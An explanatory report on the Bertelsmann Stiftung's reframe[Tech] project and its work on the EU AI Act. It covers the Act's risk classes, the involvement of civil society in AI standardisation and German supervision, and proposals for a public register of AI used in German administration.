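# The Bertelsmann Stiftung's reframe[Tech] project and the EU AI Act

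## The project, the AI Act and the question of risk classes, 2021–2022

reframe[Tech] – Algorithms for the Common Good is a project of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation in Gütersloh. The foundation runs its own research and policy projects instead of mainly funding other people's, and its staff have called it Europe's largest operational think tank. Through reframe[Tech] it publishes studies, commentary and practical guides on what algorithms and artificial intelligence do to society. Much of this work concerns the AI Act, the European Union regulation that sets common rules for AI in all member states.

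The project's stated aim is to bring the development and use of digital technology closer to the common good. Its staff complain that the risks of algorithms often go unaddressed in practice, and that companies develop the technology almost exclusively for profit and efficiency, so its potential to serve the public interest goes unused. They write for policymakers, public administration employees, and organisations and companies with a social mission, such as welfare providers. They offer policymakers suggestions for applying AI regulation in Germany, and help public administration employees, who use AI and increasingly have to supervise it, build their skills.

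Julia Gundlach and Lajla Fetic announced reframe[Tech] on 6 September 2022, in the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Technology must be aligned with the common good* (2022). It succeeded "Ethics of Algorithms", which the foundation had started in 2017. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, more than sixteen months before the launch, so anything the foundation published on the Act in 2021 or the first eight months of 2022 belongs to the earlier project. The reframe[Tech] website can be misleading because it also carries the earlier project's posts, such as the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Using algorithms to optimize the allocation of daycare slots* (2021), which is dated eleven months before the launch.

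Gundlach and Fetic set two priorities for the following three years: reducing the risks of algorithms and using their potential for the common good. To reduce the risks, the team would look for "public-interest gaps in regulatory proposals" and campaign for a public register of the AI that German authorities use. On 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, the Bertelsmann Stiftung published a *Strategy update* by Gundlach and Martin Hullin with four missions for the next eighteen months: stronger public digital infrastructure, AI skills in public administration, room for innovation in social services, and a "user-friendly and less bureaucratic" implementation of the AI Act in Germany. They included the last because the Act applies across all sectors, while Germany supervises sector by sector. The team had focused on gaps in protection in 2022, but by 2024 it was also worried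 about whether people could work with the rules.

### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act grew out of product-safety law, under which a manufacturer must show that a product meets certain requirements before selling it. As Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, describe it, the Act takes over the EU's existing machinery for health and safety and extends it to fundamental rights. How much the law demands depends on the risk, and the Commission usually draws the result as a pyramid with four levels:

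- At the top are practices that the Act bans, such as certain kinds of social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public spaces.
- Below them come high-risk systems. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as machinery or medical devices. Others serve a purpose on a list in the Act's third annex, which includes education, employment, access to public benefits and law enforcement.
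- Some systems carry only transparency duties. The provider of a chatbot, for example, must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine.
- For everything else the Act adds almost nothing.

Most of the law's obligations apply to high-risk systems. The provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, must manage its risks throughout its life, check the training data for bias and gaps, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and design the system so that a human can oversee it. The system must also be appropriately accurate and secure. Providers can show compliance by following harmonised standards written by European standards bodies. They must also enter many of these systems in an EU database. The deployer, the company or authority that uses the system in its own work, has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to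 oversee the system and, for many uses, tell those affected.

Gil Gasiola argues in *Rebuilding the pyramid* that the pyramid fails to give a comprehensive classification, and replaces it with a chain of yes-or-no decisions. The pyramid's levels overlap, since a high-risk system can also carry transparency duties. It also leaves out general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The Act gives these models separate rules, in tiers that depend on computing power, as Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI Act of the European Union* (2024) summarises. All providers of such models must provide documentation, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" have further duties. The law presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations.

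The proposal of April 2021 contained no such chapter. Negotiators added it before the talks ended with a political agreement in December 2023 in the trilogue, where Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final text of a law. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Monsees and Fuß 2026, *The AI Act in Germany*). Its provisions were to apply in stages: the bans from February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, most of the rest from August 2026, and the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027. The Commission reopened the timetable for high-risk systems with its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025.

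### Whose view a publication gives

Texts that carry the foundation's logo differ in how closely they represent the project's position. Posts and prefaces signed by project staff come closest. These include Gundlach and Fetic's launch text and a December 2022 post in which Fetic commented for the Bertelsmann Stiftung on Germany's roadmap for AI standards.

Studies that the project commissions are a less direct guide to its own views. At the project's request, the law professor Philipp Hacker examined how the Act fits with other laws in *The AI Act between Digital and Sectoral Regulations* (2024). The choice of question shows what the staff considered urgent, but the legal analysis and recommendations are Hacker's and can be attributed to the project only where its staff repeat them in their own name.

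Whether a publication with partners reflects the project's own position has to be judged case by case. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, by Hacker, Kilian and Costas, had the support of the German AI Association, an industry body, and none of the three was on the project's staff. In the preface, Asena Soydaş, a project manager at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, keeps some distance by writing that "the authors" make clear that simplification does not mean deregulation. By contrast, foundation staff wrote part of the paper on risk that Ethics of Algorithms helped to produce a year before the Commission's proposal.

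### Five classes of risk, 2020

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI, its first outline of a future law. It divided AI applications into high-risk and all others, and proposed new mandatory requirements essentially only for the high-risk ones. In general, an application counted as high-risk only if both the sector and the use were risky.

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) appeared about six weeks later. VDE, a German electrical engineering association that also sets standards, led the group with the Bertelsmann Stiftung. Two of the seventeen authors, Carla Hustedt and Lajla Fetic, worked for Ethics of Algorithms. The group called the Commission's two-way split an "oversimplification" and proposed four or five levels instead. It took its scheme from Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig, computer scientists in Kaiserslautern, who had developed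 it in 2019 for the federation of German consumer organisations.

Krafft and Zweig place each use of an AI system on a chart with two axes. The horizontal axis stands for how much harm the system could do: whether it touches fundamental rights or social justice, how many people it affects, and whether it could damage society as a whole, as a personalised selection of political news might. The vertical axis stands for how far people depend on the decision. That in turn has three parts:

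- control, meaning whether a human stands between the machine's output and the action
- switchability, meaning whether people can change to another system or avoid such systems altogether
- redress, meaning whether they can challenge a decision and have it corrected in reasonable time

A system's position on the chart depends on how it is used. The same recommendation algorithm ranks higher when it chooses job adverts than when it chooses clothing adverts, and higher still when it controls a patient's access to medicines. The group also refuses to compute harm by multiplying damage by probability, since that would put leaving the house without an umbrella before a storm on a par with a nuclear accident. The Act later defined risk as a "combination" of probability and severity, without specifying how to combine them. The group divides the chart into five classes, with duties that it offers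 as orientation for regulators.

| Class | When it applies | What the group recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Potential harm and dependence are so low that a regulator can leave the system alone; the group expects most systems here | No standing duties; a check afterwards in doubtful cases |
| 1 | Harm and dependence pass a first threshold | An interface for testing the system from outside; an explanation of its part in the wider decision process |
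| 2 | Harm and dependence are higher | Disclosure of input data, training data and the values that the system applies; results in a form that lets authorities check its quality for themselves |
| 3 | Potential damage is very high, or people do not know about the system, or it can work against their expectations | Scrutiny of the data and the learning method; only decisions that humans can understand |
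| 4 | Potential damage is too high for any use of AI, as with autonomous weapons | A ban |

A second instrument, a label modelled on the EU's energy label, was to grade each system from A to G on six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. A system's grades would stay the same wherever someone used it, and the risk class would set the minimum grades. For example, a regulator might require at least a B on every value in class 2.

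Hustedt and Fetic also backed the scheme in their own names, in a post for the Bertelsmann Stiftung on the day the paper came out. They wrote that the chart "does more justice to the diversity of application cases" than the White Paper's two categories, but added that nobody had yet tested any of these tools in practice. The post is the best evidence that the project itself, and not only the large group it belonged to, wanted finer grades of risk.

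Ten weeks later, Ethics of Algorithms answered the Commission's consultation on the White Paper with *The Urgent Need for Robust Trust*, a Bertelsmann Stiftung paper containing twelve recommendations. The paper welcomes a single European approach that would treat all vendors alike, wherever they come from. It also calls for common European rights to obtain human intervention, receive an explanation of a decision and contest it. These rights are close to what Krafft and Zweig mean by redress.

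### Hiring software under both schemes

The group never assigns hiring software to a class, though it mentions the assessment of job applications as a case that affects many people. A program that ranks applicants for a large employer scores fairly high on the horizontal axis, because it affects the right to equal treatment and may process thousands of people. Its position on the vertical axis depends on circumstances. Dependence is lower if a recruiter reads every application and treats the ranking as a hint than if the recruiter opens only the top twenty files. Applicants can avoid the program only by choosing a different employer, which helps little if every large employer in the trade buys the same product. Applicants who never learn why they were rejected also have no basis for contesting the decision.

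The program seems to belong in class 2, since the group has that class in mind when it discusses single decisions with a "significant negative impact" on people. If the employer does not disclose the program, however, it moves to class 3, where the group would permit only decisions that humans can understand. The group says that many machine-learning methods cannot meet this condition.

The Act classifies the ranking program much more directly. Its third annex lists systems for recruiting or selecting people, specifically those that target job adverts, filter applications or evaluate candidates. The program is therefore high-risk, regardless of the employer's size or the recruiter's care. The final text exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. datenrecht.ch's *Entwurf der Leitlinien zur Einstufung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen*,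 a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, gives the example of software that sorts school applications into predefined categories without judging anyone's suitability. A program that only files job applications by vacancy might be exempt in the same way, but one that ranks applicants could not be, because the exception never covers systems that profile people.

Under the chart, two employers could use the same product and fall into different classes, so the company that sold it to them would not know in advance which duties applied. The group concedes "a certain degree of vagueness" about the boundaries between classes and leaves regulators to draw them. Under the Act, the seller knows its duties in advance, but a small bakery's applicant filter falls into the same category as a multinational's. The Act also has nothing like the steps between classes 1 and 3, since the high-risk duties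 apply in full to systems on the list and not at all to others. However, it does not require the model itself to be understandable to humans, as class 3 would.

Something like the vertical axis did enter the Act elsewhere, in the rules for adding uses to the high-risk list. Before adding one, the Commission must consider how far people depend on the outcome, whether they can opt out and how easily someone can reverse the result. The foundation may not be the source of this, because according to the University of Vienna's *Regulierung als Innovationsmotor*, the Commission drew on a 2019 opinion by the German government's expert advisory body, the Data Ethics Commission, which had proposed its own five-level scheme.

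### After the proposal

The April 2021 proposal addressed part of the 2020 criticism. It replaced the simple division between high-risk and the rest with more levels, including bans at the top and a level of light transparency duties. It is unknown whether this satisfied the foundation's staff, because neither project appears to have commented publicly on the Act's risk classes in 2021 or 2022. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's English news page for Ethics of Algorithms includes the 2020 consultation paper but nothing on the proposal.

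The Act's risk classification kept changing while the Council worked on the draft, which caused problems for researchers trying to measure the law's effects. The *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023) is based on the text of April 2021 and leaves out use cases in a class that was only introduced in the version of November 2022. When Gundlach and Fetic mentioned the Act in their launch text that September, they did not discuss the risk classes. They asked how member states would enforce the law at a time when public authorities were using more and more algorithms and, in their view, urgently needed the skills to monitor them.

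## The call for civil society in standards and enforcement, from 2022

In December 2022, three months after the launch of reframe[Tech], Lajla Fetic argued that civil society organisations should help work out what the AI Act's requirements mean in practice. This work has to come before enforcement, because many of the requirements are too vague for a company to follow or an authority to check. The Act leaves much of it to private standards bodies.

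### How a standard gives a legal duty its content

A provider can hardly tell from the text alone when its product meets the Act's duty of human oversight. The European Commission has therefore asked CEN and CENELEC, which bring together national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN, to write harmonised standards. The Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* lists ten areas for the standards to cover, including human oversight, risk management and data quality. The two bodies are drafting them in a joint committee, JTC 21, which they founded in June 2021.

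The European Commission judges the draft standards by a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. It told the European Ombudsman that a requirement should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible. For the hiring program discussed above, a clause on human oversight might require that the recruiter be able to see why a candidate ranks low and change the ranking before any rejection goes out. Two testers with the same sample applications should then reach the same verdict.

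If the Commission approves a finished standard, it publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. The standards are voluntary, but the consumer groups ANEC and BEUC point out in *For a ‘Standardisation Governance Act’* (2024) that they are often the easiest and cheapest way to show compliance. Most providers assess their own high-risk systems. Martini and Botta (2024) stress in *Nationale KI-Aufsicht*, a study for reframe[Tech], that no state body tests every system before its release. For many products, then, the standard will contain the most detailed criteria anyone applies before the product reaches the market.

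### Fetic's article of 9 December 2022

Fetic wrote her article in the week after the Digital Summit in Berlin, where economics minister Robert Habeck received the second edition of the German Standardization Roadmap AI, a national plan for AI standards. She had headed the roadmap's "Sociotechnical Systems" working group with Rosmarie Steininger and Patricia Stock. The article appeared in the German news service Tagesspiegel Background, and reframe[Tech] published it in English.

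She argues that the outcome of the trilogue, due to start in 2023, would not settle whether the Act succeeded, because European standards would still have to specify the key requirements. The draft was "rather vague" on transparency and human oversight, which matter a great deal for trust in AI. Standards could make these requirements clearer and give companies something reliable to work with.

Fetic then argues that the gap is only partly technical. Whether a recruiter overrides a ranking depends on whether the software allows it, but also on the recruiter's workload and the boss's attitude to people who disagree with the software. Fetic calls such considerations sociotechnical. The standards committees consisted mainly of technical experts, so they would need civil society organisations, which in her view know how to interpret the ethical, legal and social issues.

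In theory anyone can join a standards committee, but companies dominate them, and some employ people solely to do this work. Civil society groups have mostly lacked the time and money to take part. Fetic therefore asks policymakers and standards bodies for funding and lasting structural support. She also wants experienced standards experts to work alongside the newcomers, because a group that knows a lot about discrimination may not know how to word a clause for a standard. Fetic, who ran her own working group, says it "got the ball rolling".

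The Commission's checklist limits how much of this knowledge can go into a harmonised standard. Requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. A standard can require an override function and clear instructions, but it probably can't require enough recruiters to use them, and staffing remains the deployer's responsibility.

### Who takes part

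Fetic gave no figures for the dominance of companies. Less than two months later, the project published some for a different forum, the German government's 2018 consultation on its national AI strategy. *German debate on AI governance* (2023), by the researcher Nicole Lemke and the project's Asena Soydaş, came out in German in February and in English in June. It uses the 818 comments that 91 organisations sent to the consultation, which fell under twelve topic areas fixed in advance. Lemke determined which topics each organisation emphasised and drew a network connecting types of organisation with topics, with a stronger link where a type mentioned a topic more often.

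Companies and business associations made up 45 of the 91 organisations, and together with scientific organisations they made up more than two-thirds. Only seven were public-interest groups, among them trade unions, the federation of consumer organisations and an environmental group. All types of organisation talked about technology, and the business and scientific groups also stressed the domestic economy. Labour, civil rights, health and social welfare got less attention.

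Lemke, Trein and Varone reached a similar conclusion from broader evidence in *Defining artificial intelligence*. They analysed 6,421 statements from parliamentary debates, consultations and newspapers, and found that most speakers treated AI as a matter of technology and innovation policy. These findings support a general claim about the early German debate, but they provide little evidence about standards committees, and a count of organisations does not measure influence. The consultation also took place more than two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

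The most detailed public count of JTC 21's members is in *Bias baked in* (2025) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of participants, so the group searched LinkedIn and other online sources for people described as members. It found 143, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The list is incomplete, since the Commission refers to more than 200 experts, and it relies largely on what people wrote about themselves.

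The Commission later told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together make up more than half of the committee. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. Outsiders cannot check the results, which are on an internal platform. The Commission's figure is not far from Corporate Europe Observatory's count, which leaves 45% for everyone outside companies and consultancies, and some consultants may well have called themselves independent. It also does not contradict the 9%, because it combines civil society with three other groups.

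National delegations cast the votes, so seats matter less than they seem to. EU law recognises four organisations that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses, but they have no vote. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same boss. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for BEUC, had also seen experts from different countries defend the comments of the company they all worked for.

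Still, the four organisations take an active part. The trade union confederation ETUC has led the inclusiveness task group since January 2023, and the small-business organisation chairs the working group responsible for the risk management standard. They also receive some of the public money that Fetic wanted for civil society. The EU pays the consumer organisation ANEC about €1.37 million a year on average and ETUC €366,000, but this has to cover their work on all standards, from toys to machinery. Groups without this status have a harder time. An expert from one non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents.

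### Whether participation would be enough

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, doubts in its discussion paper *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) that giving civil society money and seats would solve the problem. EU product law assumes that lawmakers settle political questions and standards bodies settle technical ones. The AI Act blurs this line. Its draft, for example, required biometric identification systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy without saying how many false matches are acceptable. Lawmakers expected standards bodies to settle such questions, but these bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret human rights law. If they leave the questions open, each company decides for itself.

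The institute supports wider participation and suggests ways to pay for it, including grants for individual experts and a central hub to help newcomers. It expects this to bring in more viewpoints, but not the legal and political guidance that the committee needs, which it looks to public institutions to provide. The Commission could write "common specifications" where standards fall short on safety and rights, and a benchmarking institute could take on questions that JTC 21 avoids. The paper draws on legal analysis and interviews with a few experts, and it describes its research as inconclusive.

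The disagreement with Fetic is about what a standards committee does. She describes standardisation as translating abstract principles into practice, and people who understand the subject can improve that translation. But if the committee is deciding how much discrimination the law tolerates, adding better-informed members does not give it the right to do so, since the consumer groups are unelected too.

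A dispute in JTC 21 offers some support to both views. International AI standards, which the committee could have adopted, define risk as risk to an organisation. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that this would have let companies weigh human rights against profit, and that nobody had challenged the definition at the international level. People in JTC 21 did challenge it, and the Commission ruled the international standard for AI management systems unsuitable. So a definition in a technical document can settle a question of rights, as the Ada Lovelace Institute feared. It also helped that people on the committee noticed the problem, although it is unclear whether they came from civil society.

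ANEC and BEUC want EU law to forbid harmonised standards from defining or interpreting ethical values or the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They suggest modelling this on DIN 820-1, the German standard in which DIN sets out its own principles of standardisation. They also want someone to check, before the Commission proposes a law, that its requirements are precise enough to hand over to standard-setters. They still want to take part in standardisation themselves, and ask for free access to committees, enough public funding and the right to chair technical committees.

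The consumer groups' line would be hard to apply to the AI Act. Suppose a test limits how much more often a hiring program may wrongly reject women than men. The limit is a number, but choosing it means interpreting the right to equal treatment, so under the groups' rule lawmakers would have to choose it. They did not do so in the AI Act, and until they do, either JTC 21 or each provider will. Even someone who thinks the committee should never have had the job therefore has a fair reason to want civil society on it. Fetic's article does not consider whether some questions should stay out of standards altogether.

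### Faster drafting and the Ombudsman's inquiry

Participation also takes time, and JTC 21 was behind schedule. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive "for information and final comments". A public enquiry, in which anyone can comment, would follow as usual. If its outcome was positive, the boards would skip the formal vote and defer all comments to the next version of the standard.

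The change weakens the position of civil society groups, although CEN and CENELEC say that they consulted the four recognised stakeholder organisations and that the process stays open. These groups have no vote, so their influence depends on taking part in the drafting, and a small group now writes six important drafts. Even valid objections raised in the enquiry may not change the first version that companies use.

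By then Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, make the minutes public and ensure a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry and sent the Commission detailed questions on 26 September 2025.

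The EU's Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in access to them. The European Commission replied that this applies only once it has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal. It said that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, arguing that a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that build AI. The Commission's position on drafts means that the public gets full access only after the important choices have been made. It is unclear whether the Ombudsman has closed the inquiry.

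The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not currently planning common specifications, though it might issue guidance during the delay. Karen Yeung, a professor quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, saw the delay as an opportunity for the Commission to write such specifications in a more open and participatory way.

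### Supervision in Germany

Member states also had to name authorities to enforce the Act. To prepare the German decision, reframe[Tech] commissioned the study by the administrative law scholars Martini and Botta, published in May 2024. They compared four existing federal agencies. The cartel office and the cybersecurity office lacked the independence the Act demands. The federal data protection commissioner had it, but the states mostly oversee data protection in private companies, and Martini and Botta feared a conflict with the commissioner's task of protecting fundamental rights. If the government wanted to treat AI supervision mainly as product and economic supervision, they recommended the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates networks such as telecommunications and energy, on condition that it became more independent.

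In their preface, Julia Gundlach and Soydaş write that central supervision can help make enforcement uniform and user-friendly, but they present the choice of agency as the authors' recommendation. The project discussed the findings with people from politics, business, research and civil society before publication.

Germany missed the Act's deadline of August 2025. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, voted on the implementing law on 11 June 2026. In *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), the digital industry association Bitkom welcomed the legal certainty. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, then approved the law, as Pappelbaum reported in July in *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (2026). The Bundesnetzagentur became the central authority, in a network with others. Botta (2026) noted in a statement on the bill that he and Martini had recommended this arrangement, though that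 does not show that their study led to it.

Fetic also commented on the bill, but by then she was writing for the appliedAI Institute for Europe, so her views no longer represented the Bertelsmann Stiftung. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, Fetic (2026) expected at least a hundred German authorities to have some part in supervision, compared with one each in Spain and Poland. She again asked for sociotechnical knowledge and an understanding of fundamental rights, especially for uses in policing, migration and the courts. She now wanted the authorities to hire people with this knowledge, whereas in 2022 she had wanted outside organisations to bring it to the committees. She also proposed that the Bundesnetzagentur search the complaints it receives for patterns and publish the results.

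Other experts at the parliamentary hearing in March 2026 wanted a formal role for outsiders. Blinn (2026) objected that the bill favoured business because it did too little to involve civil society, researchers and trade unions, and Sombetzki (2026) called for an AI advisory council. In a non-binding resolution that accompanied the law, the Bundestag mentioned advice from representatives of public administration, business, civil society and research. An advisory role is much weaker than the equal footing Fetic had demanded for civil society in standardisation.

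## The proposal for a register of AI in German public administration, 2023

Civil society groups can question an authority's AI system only if they know that the authority uses it, and in Germany they often don't. Gundlach and Fetic announced at the launch of reframe[Tech] that the project would campaign for a public register. Two months later, in November 2022, the Bertelsmann Stiftung commissioned a research institute, the Institut für Innovation und Technik (iit), to find out whether Germany was ready for one and how it could work. Vanessa Weeke reported the results a year later in *Transparente digitale Verwaltung* (2023).

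The iit held interviews and workshops with people from federal, state and local government, civil society, research and IT service providers, and with experts on registers abroad. Weeke quotes some of them anonymously but does not systematically count their opinions or say how many people took part. She writes that a large share rated a register very positively and that all of them preferred one central register to several. This is good evidence of which arguments people were making, but it cannot show how many German officials want a register, and those who thought the idea a waste of time may have stayed away from the workshops.

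The study is closer to the project's position than Martini and Botta's study of AI supervision is. The foundation names Weeke and Gundlach as the people responsible for the register study, and Weeke uses "we" when making recommendations. In the preface, Gundlach, who headed reframe[Tech], calls a register an important step towards transparency and warns against a patchwork of separate registers.

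### The case for a register

People who do not know that software helped decide their case cannot ask whether it used the wrong data or treated them unfairly. Weeke's main cautionary example is the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly demanded childcare benefits back in more than 20,000 cases between 2013 and 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The tax authority had used algorithmic systems that treated dual nationality and "foreign-sounding names" as signs of possible fraud. If it had been required to publish these criteria, someone outside the authority might have objected years earlier.

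Her other example, software that set pupils' marks in England in 2020, fits less well because the pupils knew about it. The software gave about 40% of them lower marks than their teachers had recommended, and pupils at schools with weaker past results suffered most. After protests, the government dropped these marks within days, so the case is better evidence of what people can do once they know about such software.

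Even federal AI systems were hard to find in Germany. The public knew of them mainly because the left-wing party Die Linke had put two parliamentary questions to the government, in 2022 and 2023. The answers listed more than 100 AI applications in twelve ministries and the agencies below them. Some answer enquiries about vehicle tax and customs law, and others analyse reports of suspected money laundering or forecast migration. Weeke found only scattered examples in states and municipalities, mostly trials, with no information on whether they had worked.

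Gundlach also expects a register to increase trust. In a 2023 survey, 21% of respondents rejected AI in public administration under any circumstances. She thinks this is largely because people don't know where authorities use it. She may be right, but some people will like an authority less once they learn what its software does. Weeke offers no evidence on how the registers abroad have affected trust.

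Officials hoped a register would help them learn from other authorities, find partners and show off their own projects. These benefits could persuade them to fill it in, but they might enter mostly success stories, which are of little use to someone who wants to contest a decision.

Weeke cites Amsterdam as evidence that a central register attracts more entries. The city opened its own register in 2020 and had entered only four applications by 2023, but it had 27 in the Dutch national register, which went online in December 2022. Both registers were voluntary, so a legal duty cannot explain the difference. But this is only one city, and the national register opened after the benefits scandal, when the government expected entries for high-risk algorithms to become compulsory under the AI Act. By September 2023 the national register had 166 entries, about one in six of them from Amsterdam.

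### Five recommendations and the objections to them

Weeke makes five recommendations:

- Germany should have one central register, because more entries in one place make it more useful.
- A federal body should take charge, ideally on the basis of a law. Authorities are short of staff, and a purely voluntary register would probably fail.
- All entries should follow a common data standard, so that users can compare them. Germany could build on the Dutch standard and on one that seven European cities, including Mannheim, developed through the network Eurocities.
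- Officials should get training, guidance and a hotline. Authorities also need the money to update their entries and answer questions from the public.
- An IT provider with enough staff should host the register permanently, on a platform that federal, state and local authorities can all reach.

Whether a register does more than advertise AI systems depends on the information it requires. An entry giving only the title and purpose of the Dutch fraud software, for example, would have made it look harmless. Weeke cites a 2023 proposal by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that studies automated decision-making. Under the proposal, each entry would give the system's purpose and its place in the decision process, who developed it and who uses it, basic information about its decision model, its methods, and the checks on quality, security and data protection.

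Some participants doubted that there was enough to list, and one said that their authority used no AI. The parliamentary answers weaken this objection at federal level, though it may hold for many municipalities. IT companies worried about their trade secrets. Authorities reserved the right to leave out sensitive uses, for example in police work, to protect personal data and avoid harming their operations. None of the five recommendations settles how to handle trade secrets or sensitive uses. Exemptions for the police and similar authorities matter a great deal, because Weeke writes that information is hardest to get in risky areas such as migration management.

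The recurring objection was paperwork. Officials feared a "bureaucratic monster" that would tie up staff and money, and a duty to register might discourage authorities from trying AI. Weeke replies that the register has to be useful to the officials who fill it in. She does not estimate the cost of an entry, so her study cannot show whether the benefit would justify the work.

The recommendation on training connects the register with the project's work on AI skills. In September 2023 the Bertelsmann Stiftung had published a study by Derya Catakli and Michael Puntschuh of these skills in public administration. According to Weeke's summary, many of the skills officials need are not new and go beyond technical knowledge, but officials have to learn to apply them to AI. Skills became one of the project's four missions in July 2024, but the register did not.

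The Act at first supported this work by requiring providers and deployers, including authorities, to ensure from February 2025 that their staff knew enough about AI. The final Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), weakened this duty. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level.

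### What the EU database leaves out

The AI Act has its own register, an EU database in which providers enter their high-risk systems. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems, while private companies that only use them may register voluntarily. The database would only partly overlap with Weeke's register.

| | National register proposed by Weeke | EU database |
|---|---|---|
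| Systems | AI that authorities use, whatever its risk | High-risk systems for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, and systems in those areas that the provider considers not high-risk |
| Public bodies | Federal, state and local authorities in Germany | Authorities at all levels in every member state, and EU institutions, if they use a listed high-risk system |
| Police and migration | Left open | Entries in a section closed to the public |

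The European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* gives only a partial view of AI use in the EU, because most AI is not high-risk and private users need not register. The Commission nevertheless writes on the home page, which is still marked "POC" (proof of concept), that the database gives "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU". If a provider decides that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, the provider must still register it, but the authorities that use it need not register their use. Software that only sorts school applications into categories might therefore appear in the database without a record of which school authorities have bought it.

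Under the AI Act, neither the developer of the federal system that answers enquiries about vehicle tax nor the customs administration, which collects the tax, would have to register it. The system is not a safety component of a regulated product. The Act's third annex covers systems that evaluate whether people are entitled to public benefits, but this one only gives information. If it is a chatbot, the Act's transparency duty applies, but little else does.

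Suppose a car owner with a disability asks the system whether she qualifies for a tax exemption, and it wrongly tells her that she doesn't. She never applies, so no official makes a decision that she could appeal. A national register with the fields that AlgorithmWatch proposed would list the system's purpose, the office that runs it, the developer, the method and the checks on its answers. Even if she never read the entry, an advice centre that had heard of several such cases could use it to find out whom to ask and whether anyone had tested the answers about exemptions.

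### The federal marketplace and its critics

The federal government has since set up the "Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten" (marketplace of AI possibilities), a platform that shows ministries and agencies what others are doing with AI. The advisory centre behind it also presents it as the federal administration's transparency register. Weeke's proposal was meant to serve both officials and the public, and the platform serves officials better.

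AlgorithmWatch disputes this. In *Ein verbindliches KI-Transparenzregister für Deutschland*, Vieth-Ditlmann, Lorenz and Botta (2025) counted only 48 applications in live use on the platform in April 2025. They found many of the entries incomprehensible. Entries are voluntary, and nobody checks their quality. The 48 can't be compared exactly with the 100 or more from the parliamentary answers, which may include trials. Still, the platform was probably incomplete, since it listed fewer than half as many applications two years later, while authorities were using more AI.

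Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues want a compulsory register for the federal government and the states, covering all AI in productive use whatever its risk. The authority that coordinates the AI Act in Germany would run the register and check its entries, and could impose penalties, including fines. Each entry would describe the responsible institution, the system, its risks and what the institution does about them. The proposal excludes detailed information on training data, on the grounds that it changes often and would take officials more work than its value to most readers justifies.

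The proposal also covers secrecy, a question Weeke left open. Registration would be the rule, even for police and border control. An authority that wanted to keep a system secret would have to justify this case by case to the register's supervisor, who would be outside the authority and would report regularly on such decisions. Trade secrets would also have to be weighed in each case and could not automatically block publication.

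The proposal's exclusion of tests and pilot projects is harder to defend. It keeps the register short and saves officials from describing systems that may never go into service. But if a job centre tries out a program on real applicants for six months, a mistake affects them as much as it would after the trial. The proposal defines productive use broadly enough that such a trial might count, yet it also lists pilot projects among the exclusions.

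The greatest obstacle is constitutional, and Weeke does not discuss it. Under the constitution, federal law can impose a register on state authorities only where they carry out federal law. Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues therefore recommend a constitutional amendment, and saw an opportunity for one in the 2025 coalition agreement, which planned to give the federal government more power over digital administration. Their second choice is a treaty between the federal government and the states. Under a treaty, a central supervisor with real powers would intrude on the states' autonomy, so supervision would probably have to be divided among them.

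Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch proposed a more modest register at the Bundestag hearing on the German implementing law in March 2026. The government's bill contained no register, and she asked for a compulsory one for federal authorities only, under the Bundesnetzagentur. The states and municipalities could use it as a model, and it would exchange data with the EU database to avoid duplicate work. She also argued that the Act leaves room for national registers, because the Netherlands already had one and EU lawmakers would have had to state explicitly that the EU database was meant to replace it.

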